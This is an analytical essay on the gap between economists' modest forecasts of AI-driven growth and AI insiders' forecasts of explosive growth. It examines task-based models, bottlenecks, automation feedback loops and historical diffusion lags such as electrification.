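# Economists' disciplinary identity and skepticism toward transformative AI forecasts

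## The gap between the forecasts and the possible reasons for it

Economists and people who build AI have published very different forecasts of how much it will speed up economic growth. The economist Tom Cunningham collected many of these in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), where most of the economists' estimates are that AI will add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Moll and Imas report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has talked of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, has written of 30 percent or more.

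Growth here means the increase, after inflation, in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 30 percent doubles in under three. Even small differences compound. US GDP is about $32 trillion, and Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) calculates that an extra 1.3 points of growth a year would leave it about 13 percent, or some $4 trillion, bigger after a decade than it would otherwise have been. An extra 30 points a year, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent, would leave it about thirteen times as big as it would otherwise have been.

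Some economists do not share their profession's skepticism. In *Machines of mind*, the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) reason that if AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. Their most optimistic projection spreads that gain over ten years and adds one percentage point a year for faster innovation, for a total of about 2.8 percentage points a year. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model much faster growth, which reaches about 18 percent a year in their scenario where artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform every task humans can) arrives within 20 years.

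Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, takes the other side. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described AI as an extension of computing that would blend into the existing 2 percent growth. He guessed that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home, far less than the 60 percent the three economists started from, though their category is broader. Three months later he had reversed his low opinion of AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). This change concerned programming and doesn't by itself imply a different GDP forecast.

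### What the numbers measure

Cunningham's entries do not all measure the same thing. Some concern labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. The research organization RAND splits its growth into three parts that add up:

growth in labor productivity = better labor quality + more capital per worker + total factor productivity growth

Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain, is economists' usual measure of technical progress. A gain in TFP normally brings a larger gain in labor productivity, because firms respond by investing more. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply the TFP gain by about 1.5 to get the labor productivity gain.

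The selection below runs from Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, up to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. Between them are the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, and three international bodies: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

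| Forecaster | Date | Points a year | What the number is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 0.07 | US TFP over ten years |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP to 2035 |
| IMF | April 2025 | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
| OECD | June 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labor productivity in highly exposed countries such as the US |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | 0.68–1.3 | Productivity over the next decade |
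| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | 1.5 | US labor productivity after widespread adoption |
| BIS | May 2024 | 2.5 | GDP, assuming AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | 2.8 | Illustrative projection |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 18 | Total growth if AI automates all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | March 2025 | 30 | Total world growth by 2035 in its model |

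AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts at 25-fold, but this mixes time periods by dividing 18 percent a year by Acemoglu's 0.71 percent over ten years. On an annual basis, the ratio is about 250.

Some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table also comes from comparing different kinds of statement. Acemoglu gives an unconditional forecast, his overall best estimate. Korinek and Suh estimate what follows if AI reaches a stated level, and they don't say how likely that is. The 30 percent at the bottom of the table is also a model's output. Epoch AI built the model, GATE, to bridge the gap between economists and AI practitioners, as Potlogea and Ho explain in *AI and explosive growth redux*. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote that he does not personally predict average US growth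 of 30 percent over the next ten years.

People who publish forecasts may not represent their colleagues' views. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, found that academic economists and AI company employees had the same median forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth.

### Transformative AI, explosive growth and the usual pattern

Transformative AI, broadly, is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Numerical definitions vary widely. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set the threshold at total factor productivity (TFP) growth of at least three to five times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If TFP normally grows by about 1 percent a year, 3 to 5 percent would qualify. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set the threshold at 20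 to 30 percent annual growth in gross world product (global GDP). Two people who both expect "transformative AI" can therefore expect growth rates some 20 percentage points apart.

The term "explosive growth" is used more consistently. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy defines it as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls that pace unprecedented even for poor countries catching up with rich ones.

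Most economists place AI in the more familiar category of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, are used by most industries and keep improving. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence that generative AI is one. The label implies that AI is important, but also that there will be a diffusion lag, the time between a technology becoming available and its showing up in economy-wide output. Firms had to reorganize before electricity or early computers did much for them, and the gains took decades to appear in national statistics. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek think the lag may be shorter this time, since software needs no new factories and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

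### Five explanations and what each predicts

At least five things could produce the gap, and several may be at work together. They do predict different observations, though.

The gap may exist simply because the two groups have different beliefs about AI capabilities. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equations with three sets of assumptions about what AI can do and how widely firms use it. Under modest assumptions, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Under extreme assumptions, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by that year and growth reaches 15 percent. Different assumptions about AI can therefore produce much of the published range of forecasts without any disagreement about economics.

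If the gap came mainly from different beliefs about AI capabilities, it should mostly close when both groups answer a question that specifies how capable AI is. Economists who use the strongest systems daily should also give forecasts closer to those of AI insiders. People's exposure to these systems does vary, according to an October 2026 estimate by Karpathy, reported in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, that about 20 million people use frontier-grade models professionally while some 6 billion have barely used a language model.

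The views of Ben Moll and Alex Imas don't fit this account well. Both economists believe that the explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and their baseline is 4 to 5 percent. Their disagreement with Amodei is about the economy, which suggests that the gap comes from different economic models.

In that case the gap should survive when capabilities are held fixed, and it should be traceable to particular assumptions. Economists should also disagree with one another whenever they choose different assumptions. One candidate is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. When it is below 1, whatever stays scarce limits total output, however fast the rest improves. But Korinek and Suh assume a value below 1 and still reach 18 percent, because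 in their scenario no human task remains to act as the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, likewise report that growth models often yield explosive growth when AI can replace labor on "most or all" tasks. The result may depend heavily on whether AI can replace labor on all tasks or only on most of them.

A forecast can also depend on which period of history it uses for comparison. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 if it resembles the American computer boom of the late 1990s. Davidson compares two longer records. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, with no sign of acceleration. Over 10,000 years, though, growth in world output has accelerated. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3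 percent a year, then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3. A naive extrapolation of this longer pattern puts 30 percent growth a few decades away.

If the period of history people consider determines their forecasts, showing them a different period should change those forecasts. Davidson describes an earlier survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average below 5 percent a year to 2100. The organizers had shown them growth data for 1900–2000 and nothing earlier, so we can't tell from their answers whether they had rejected the longer record or just hadn't considered it.

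The remaining explanations concern the forecasters themselves. Economists might learn gradualism, the expectation that even large technical changes alter aggregate growth slowly and modestly, during their training, or the field might attract people who already think that way. Either way, gradualism could become part of economists' disciplinary identity, their sense of belonging to a field that has standards for a serious claim and penalties for breaking them. If so, their forecasts should differ from those of other informed groups, such as superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate predictions), even when both groups have the same information and accept the same assumptions about AI. Economists should also revise their forecasts more slowly as AI improves. Following students through a doctorate could help separate training from selection, because training should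 widen the gap during the degree, while selection should make it visible from the start. AI laboratories also select people, and if that matters, their staff should expect larger effects from AI than equally knowledgeable AI researchers who never applied to work there.

The instructions for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference on transformative AI, held in September 2025, hint at such a default. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall that the organizers asked participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that the technology exists. The organizers evidently expected disbelief, but they received sixteen papers, so economists were willing to work on the question once someone else had supplied the premise.

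Finally, concern for reputation and motivated reasoning are easy to confuse. An economist who fears looking credulous may privately expect 6 percent growth but publish a forecast of 2 percent. In that case, anonymous surveys should produce higher forecasts than signed papers, especially from people without tenure. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has a reason to want. It changes the private belief, so anonymity would not remove it. Instead, people should look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence of the same quality.

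AI insiders also have incentives. An executive's prediction of 10 to 15 percent growth implies a large market for the company's product. If incentives drive growth forecasts, people's estimates should rise after they join an AI company and fall after they leave. Korinek published the 18 percent scenario in 2024, two years before the Anthropic Institute issued his joint paper with Jones, so his connection to the institute is a poor explanation for that scenario.

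### Why the cause of a belief does not settle its truth

Even if economists' training explains most of the gap, their forecasts could still be right. If that training teaches them to expect growth near 2 percent, it teaches a rule of thumb that would have worked well for an American forecaster over most long periods since 1870, through electrification and the arrival of the computer. The same rule would have failed at the Industrial Revolution, and forecasters can't use it to tell when another exception is coming.

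How much to trust the steady record depends partly on the forecast horizon. Davidson gives it more weight for the near future, because its data are recent and better, and gives the long acceleration more weight for distant dates. Most of the forecasts in Cunningham's table stop around 2035, a period for which the case for caution is strongest. Moll and Imas similarly limit their claim and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

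The cause does matter for how much an outsider should learn from economists' agreement. Ten economists who reach a low number independently are better evidence than ten who absorbed it from the same teachers. Shared methods raise the same problem, so the table has fewer independent estimates than rows. The IMF adapted Acemoglu's framework, and Penn Wharton and Acemoglu used the same estimate of the share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate. The BIS, higher up the table, took its 1.5-point assumption partly from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

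A cautious starting point also makes slow revision hard to interpret. Suppose an economist gives explosive growth a 1 percent chance and an AI researcher gives it 30 percent, and both then see evidence that is five times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by five, which moves the economist to about 5 percent and the researcher to about 68. The economist moves 4 points and the researcher 38, even though they respond to the evidence in exactly the same way. Showing that economists resist evidence would require comparing changes in odds, which can't be calculated from a single number for GDP growth.

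## How growth theory yields both small and explosive forecasts

Acemoglu's forecast is the lowest in Cunningham's table and also the easiest to check, because it comes from multiplying four numbers. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates how much AI will raise US TFP over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate, the saving in labor costs on each one, and labor's share of the total cost:

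0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

Acemoglu estimates that AI will change 4.6 percent of all tasks within ten years and make them about 15 percent cheaper. That would raise TFP by 0.71 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year. Versions of the paper differ slightly, and a critical reply, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, quotes 0.06 percent a year. Acemoglu thinks even 0.71 percent may be too high. The early experiments measured AI's savings on easy-to-learn tasks, and he expects smaller savings where a good decision depends on context. Allowing for this, he estimates a gain of less than 0.53 percent over the decade.

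Cunningham traces the 20 percent figure to Eloundou and colleagues (2023) and the 23 percent figure to Svanberg and colleagues (2024). Svanberg's team studied computer vision, so Acemoglu in effect assumes that language models will be about as profitable for firms to adopt as computer vision.

The table below raises his inputs one at a time, and then all together.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
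| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| AI could affect 60 percent of tasks | 2.1% | 0.2 |
| Firms automate 80 percent of those tasks | 2.5% | 0.2 |
| Labor costs fall by 50 percent | 1.3% | 0.1 |
| All three | 13.7% | 1.3 |

Raising any one input alone leaves the gain below a quarter of a point a year. Raising all three multiplies the original gain by 19, to the top of Aghion and Bunel's range. The three would probably rise together, since a more capable AI can do more tasks, is worth using on more of them and saves more on each. So a moderate disagreement about what AI can do may lead to a large one about growth. Aghion and Bunel, for example, put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times his result.

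The formula also has a ceiling. If AI could do every task, firms used it everywhere and labor costs fell to zero, the first three inputs would all be 1 and TFP would rise by 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year over ten years. No inputs can make this formula produce growth of 30 percent a year, so anyone who forecasts explosive growth must be using a different model as well as different numbers.

### Why the multiplication works only for small changes

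Acemoglu's multiplication rests on Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small productivity improvement in one activity raises TFP by the size of the improvement times the activity's weight in the economy. If trucking has a weight of 2 percent and becomes 10 percent more productive, TFP rises by 0.2 percent.

This is convenient because nobody has to work out how the rest of the economy adjusts. Some truckers will change jobs and some firms will ship more goods, but in an efficient economy firms already use workers and machines where they are worth most, so moving a few of them elsewhere adds almost nothing to the direct saving.

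When the change is large, the weights change too. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for half of all costs. If those tasks become 1 percent cheaper, output rises by about 0.5 percent, and it hardly matters how easily other tasks can replace them. If they become free, the gain depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace one another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Output can at most quadruple if the elasticity is 0.5, because the other tasks are still scarce, but it has no limit if the elasticity is 1 or more.

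The approximation is still fairly accurate for the most optimistic row of the table. An exact calculation with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a gain of about 17 percent over ten years, instead of 14. Hulten's theorem fails badly only as costs approach zero over a large part of the economy, but people who expect explosive growth have that case in mind. Their models also center on AI's effect on the pace of research, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out.

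### What happens when output can buy more workers

An ordinary economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what economists' models imply if AI removes this limit. When machines and workers are hard to substitute for each other, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, because there are too few people to work with it. Output per person eventually grows only as fast as technology makes workers more productive.

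If machines can do everything that workers do, an economy can use its savings to add labor as well as capital by building more machines. In the simplest model of this kind, ignoring wear and tear, the growth rate is the share of output saved times the yearly output per dollar of capital. An economy that saved 20 percent of its output and produced 40 cents a year per dollar of capital would grow by 8 percent a year. If better technology raised the 40 cents to $1.50, it would grow by 30 percent a year.

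In a related model from 2001, the economist Robin Hanson assumed that computing halves in price every two years. Growth jumps from 4.3 to 45 percent a year once robots become cheaper than workers. Land is the only input in the model that nobody can produce, and Trammell and Korinek's simplified version shows how much growth depends on land's share of income. Suppose technology makes capital 4 percent more productive each year, and capital earns 30 percent of income, labor 60 percent and land 10 percent. Growth is 1.7 percent a year before robots replace workers and 36 percent afterwards. If land earns 30 percent and labor 40, growth afterwards is only 9 percent. And if other inputs can't easily replace land, as in a model by Korinek and Stiglitz, land eventually earns almost all income and limits output.

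Building robots may also require people. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which growth takes off only if robots are good enough at making robots that an extra one in the robot factory adds more than one to the total supply. Otherwise human labor in the robot factories becomes the scarce input, and output rises only to a higher plateau.

Erdil and Besiroglu try to put a price on an AI worker in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and that enough computer hardware to match it costs around $15,000. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

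$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. At $15,000 a worker, s has to be about 20 percent, a rate Western countries have often reached. Hardware prices and technology stay constant in this calculation, which makes it conservative. But it also assumes software that is as efficient as the brain and AI workers that are as productive as the average American, and these are large assumptions.

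Automated research adds another feedback loop. More output pays for more AI researchers, and their ideas raise output again. Working against this, new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if

β + r > 1

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when every input that the economy can produce rises by 1 percent, and r is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1 percent. They take r from a study by Bloom and colleagues, whose estimates for the United States imply that it is about 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition in different notation.

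Today the economy can produce machines and buildings but not workers. Capital earns about 42 percent of income in American business, which suggests a β of roughly 0.42. The sum is then 0.74, too low for growth to explode. If AI makes labor something the economy can produce, β approaches 1 and the sum comes to about 1.3. The argument requires AI to turn labor into something that money can buy in any quantity, but not to make unusually brilliant discoveries.

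Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by 2100. They warn against confidence in that number because it relies on economic models in untested conditions, and because regulation, land or energy could hold growth back. Trammell and Korinek read the estimate as conditional on artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving this century, which would make it a weaker claim. They give no probability themselves. Davidson's 2021 report, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarize it, gives explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Davidson argues that until about 1900 more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, and that falling birth rates then broke this feedback loop, which AI could restore.

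### Bottlenecks

The condition above assumes that each input's share of income is fixed. Most economists who are skeptical of explosive growth think that the share going to whatever AI can't do would rise, and that this would slow overall growth.

The economist William Baumol described this mechanism, known as Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. In a standard example, musicians take as long to play a quartet as they did a century ago, but their wages have to keep up with those in industries where productivity has risen sharply. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As people spend a growing share of their income on things nobody has learned to produce faster, overall economic growth drifts toward the pace of the slowest sectors.

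Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in a 2019 paper. In their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but the remaining human tasks limit growth. This can explain why a century of automation has not raised the growth rate, and it means an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow slowly. The model also allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

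A small example shows how strong bottlenecks can be. Suppose that an economy has ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.5. Its output is then

Y = 10 ÷ (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀)

where each y is the amount of one task that gets done. With one unit of each task, output is 1. Now suppose that AI makes five of the tasks costless and supplies them without limit. Five of the fractions fall to zero, and output is 10 ÷ 5, or 2. An infinite amount of half of all work has only doubled output. If AI makes nine tasks costless, output is 10.

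These results assume that the people who used to do the automated tasks now do nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks and are just as good at them, the effect is much larger. With five tasks left, each gets twice as much labor, and output rises to 4 instead of 2. With one task left, that task gets ten times as much labor, and output rises to 100 instead of 10. The table below gives the same calculation for other elasticities. In each pair, the lower number applies if displaced workers stay idle and the higher one if they all move.

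| Share of tasks made costless | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 percent | output × 1.2 to 1.7 | × 1.4 to 2.0 | × 1.7 to 2.4 |
| 50 percent | × 1.3 to 2.7 | × 2 to 4 | × 2.8 to 5.7 |
| 90 percent | × 2.7 to 27 | × 10 to 100 | × 32 to 316 |

Economists who stress bottlenecks often give examples from the low end of these ranges. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, because software is about 2 percent of GDP. They put cognitive work at half of labor income and a third of GDP, and calculate that infinite automation of all of it would raise output by less than 20 percent with an elasticity of 0.3. Both examples assume that displaced workers don't move to other jobs. If the half of the workforce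 displaced from cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be about 48 percent. Some would do those jobs less well, so the gain would presumably fall between these two figures.

All of these are one-time gains in the level of output, and the growth rate depends on how quickly they arrive. Doubling output over a generation is ordinary growth, while doubling it in five years means growth of 15 percent a year. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments for explosive growth is that even temporary gains can produce extreme growth rates if automation happens fast enough.

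It also helps to explain the results of GATE, Epoch AI's model. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE may exceed 20 percent a year when AI is capable of only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent requires about 50 to 70 percent of them. GATE does include bottlenecks, and its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6. According to the table, making 30 percent of tasks costless at that elasticity multiplies output by 1.7 to 2.4. Spread over five years, this is 11 to 20 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3 it would be 3 to 11 percent. (GATE is far more detailed than this, but I would expect most readers to find the simple version easier to check.)

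Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's growth rates by changing three assumptions. They assumed that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI could automate, and that displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three changes, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. They conclude that bottlenecks are weaker than skeptics think.

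Potlogea and Ho don't trust GATE's default path, though. It has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and it implies that the optimal AI investment in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest actual commitments, was $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the discrepancy. Investors may be too cautious, or they may see obstacles that GATE leaves out, such as the slow spread of new technologies and the difficulty of building robots. GATE also leaves out some things that would speed up growth, including general improvements in technology. Still, a model that misses current investment by this much is weak evidence about when rapid growth will start.

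In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) reaches a conclusion nearly opposite to GATE's 30 percent figure. He argues that growth will accelerate only after people have automated the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. To support this with historical evidence, he and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at their actual pace on the tasks they already did. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks, because improving machines at the same tasks soon runs into bottlenecks.

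For this estimate, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". If the automation rates were half as high, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

To project future growth, they set the elasticity at 0.3 and simulate two speeds of progress. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be on the current trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income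 is impossible, so the model must stop applying sometime before then. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about double the actual rate, so it is better to treat it as an extreme case than as a forecast.

Even the slow simulation is less reassuring for gradualists than it looks. In its baseline version, the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without reaching it, and growth rises over centuries to 19 percent a year.

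These numbers are also still changing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), written in early March, cites an earlier draft of *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In the July version, the fastest case has 13 percent growth by 2040, even though that version lowers the elasticity to 0.2.

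*Weak links and limits to economic growth* accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework and still predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. It predicts that around 2030 robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person, while Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. The paper attributes nearly all of the disagreement to this difference. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent scenario avoids human bottlenecks in the same way. So the two sides may agree about how bottlenecks work and disagree about when robots will be able to do physical jobs such as rewiring a house, which growth theory does little to predict.

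### Do the low forecasts assume that AI stops improving?

Critics say the low forecasts model the spread of existing AI and assume that its progress stops. This is largely true of Acemoglu's calculation. Its inputs describe what AI could do, and what it cost to use, in about 2023 and 2024. The calculation assumes that firms have ten years to adopt that technology, while the set of tasks AI can do and the savings on each task stay fixed.

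This criticism applies less to some other forecasts. The Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that labor cost savings will grow from about 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, though it leaves out new products and quality improvements. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over new tasks as they improve each year.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* criticizes their model more narrowly. The model is fitted to more than 40 years of data, which gives little weight to the last three to five years, when AI changed most. It also has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines together. Companies therefore can't aim their research at the worst bottlenecks, though they would have every reason to, and AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. Both omissions slow growth in the model. But according to the essay, suggesting extensions is much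 easier than building a model that includes them, and nobody knows yet how much they would change the results.

Acemoglu's approach is defensible because other people can check a measured saving of 27 percent, whereas one can assume almost anything about what AI will do in 2034. New technologies also tend to spread slowly, so a ten-year estimate may depend more on the systems firms adopt in the next few years than on those laboratories build near the end of the period. Relying on projected capabilities instead can produce results like GATE's 23 percent growth in 2027.

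This defense gets weaker as the forecast gets longer. When economists at the IMF adapted Acemoglu's framework to Europe, they shortened the horizon to five years because the framework doesn't capture longer-term transformation. Holding AI's abilities constant over ten years is itself an incautious prediction about AI. A forecaster who isn't sure how fast AI will improve should use a range of inputs, most of them higher than the current measurements. The low forecast is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 and 2024 will eventually contribute.

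### What the models leave open

Economists' models can produce almost any growth rate in the published range, so economists must be choosing among those models on grounds other than theory. Trammell and Korinek think the choice is partly habit, and attribute the profession's neglect of explosive growth to a "widespread norm" of studying only scenarios in which long-run growth is roughly constant. Even Aghion, Jones and Jones, whom they credit with taking AI's potential most seriously, paid less attention to the case where machines easily replace researchers, partly because it leads so readily to explosive growth.

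This norm is reasonable because growth in rich countries has been roughly constant for more than a century, and a model in which ordinary investment sets off explosive growth would have failed to predict that. But models that fit the past equally well can imply different futures. Jones and Tonetti run their slow simulation under three assumptions about the share of tasks machines end up doing. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without reaching it, growth keeps rising gradually. All three versions fit the same data since 1950, and their paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

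## What the history of technology and growth supports

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Over that time the country adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet, and none of them moved growth away from 2 percent for long. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, called the chart of this record one of his favorite graphs in economics. Growth stayed at about 2 percent even as computing power became 100 million times cheaper in the half-century after 1970. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that someone who knew in 1970 that this would happen might well have predicted an unrecognizable economy.

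In an essay reposted in Mathers (2023), *Interesting shallow round-up of reasons to be skeptical*, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang write that trend growth in income per person has never exceeded 3 percent a year in whichever country led the world economy at the time. They conclude that only strong evidence should make anyone expect something hugely different.

It's odd that such different inventions all left growth where it was. Jones argues that ideas are getting harder to find, so the economy needs a new big idea every so often just to keep growing at the same rate. In *The Great Inflection*, Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debate explosive growth, and Clancy, the economist of the two, gives a numerical version of Jones's explanation. He assumes that inventing things takes many different tasks, all of them essential, and that each task needs 1 percent more hours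 every year. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the people they free can supply just enough extra hours on the remaining tasks to keep growth constant.

If this is right, each new technology contributed a lot, and growth would have fallen without it. A forecaster could believe both that AI will add 1.3 points a year, as Aghion and Bunel estimate from electricity, and that total growth will stay near 2 percent. The steady record supports forecasts of total growth near 2 percent, but not Acemoglu's estimate that AI itself will contribute only 0.07 points, which has to be judged on its inputs.

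### Why electric motors took so long to pay off

The electric motor is the usual evidence that new technologies take a long time to spread. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why electrification was slow to raise factory productivity. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many firms at first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, which saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. A firm could then remove the shafts, put up a lighter single-story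 building and arrange the machines in the order the work required. But few firms wanted to scrap a steam-era plant that still worked.

Several changes coincided in the 1920s. Electricity had become much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced factories' own generators. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Investment was also strong, so firms were building new plants. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

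This history supports expecting a long delay, but not a small effect. If AI did for the whole economy what electrification and the changes around it did for manufacturing, TFP growth would reach the 3 to 5 percent that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal count as transformative. In the 1920s, TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing but by only 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole.

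The size of the gain also depended on the country. British factories began electrifying later and then did so faster, but TFP growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American management and the supply of high school graduates.

Economists and policy analysts still use electrification as a guide to AI. In Senate testimony in June 2026, the policy analyst Will Rinehart cited David's account as a central precedent (Rinehart 2026). He had earlier pointed out, in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (Rinehart 2024), that tractors took 20 years to spread from the Wheat Belt to the Corn Belt, and that automatic machines took nearly a century to replace hand-operated telephone switchboards. David and Wright themselves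 recommended "a cautious, even skeptical attitude" toward forecasts based on the analogy. They thought it could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a productivity surge would come, or when.

People who accept the analogy between AI and electricity can still disagree by about 30 years on when AI's productivity gains will come, depending on which events they match. In *The AI Moment*, Mary Daly (2026), who heads the San Francisco Fed, counts nearly 100 years from the discoveries of Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry in the 1830s to the productivity gains of the 1920s. She dates the origins of AI to the 1940s and 1950s, so the same delay would put its gains around the 2030s or 2040s. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 instead corresponds to Edison's commercial lighting in 1879, the gains would come in the 2060s.

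Averages over many technologies depend less on any single case. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that adoption came an average of 45 years after invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, which covers 31 technologies and 139 countries, reports an average of 41 years.

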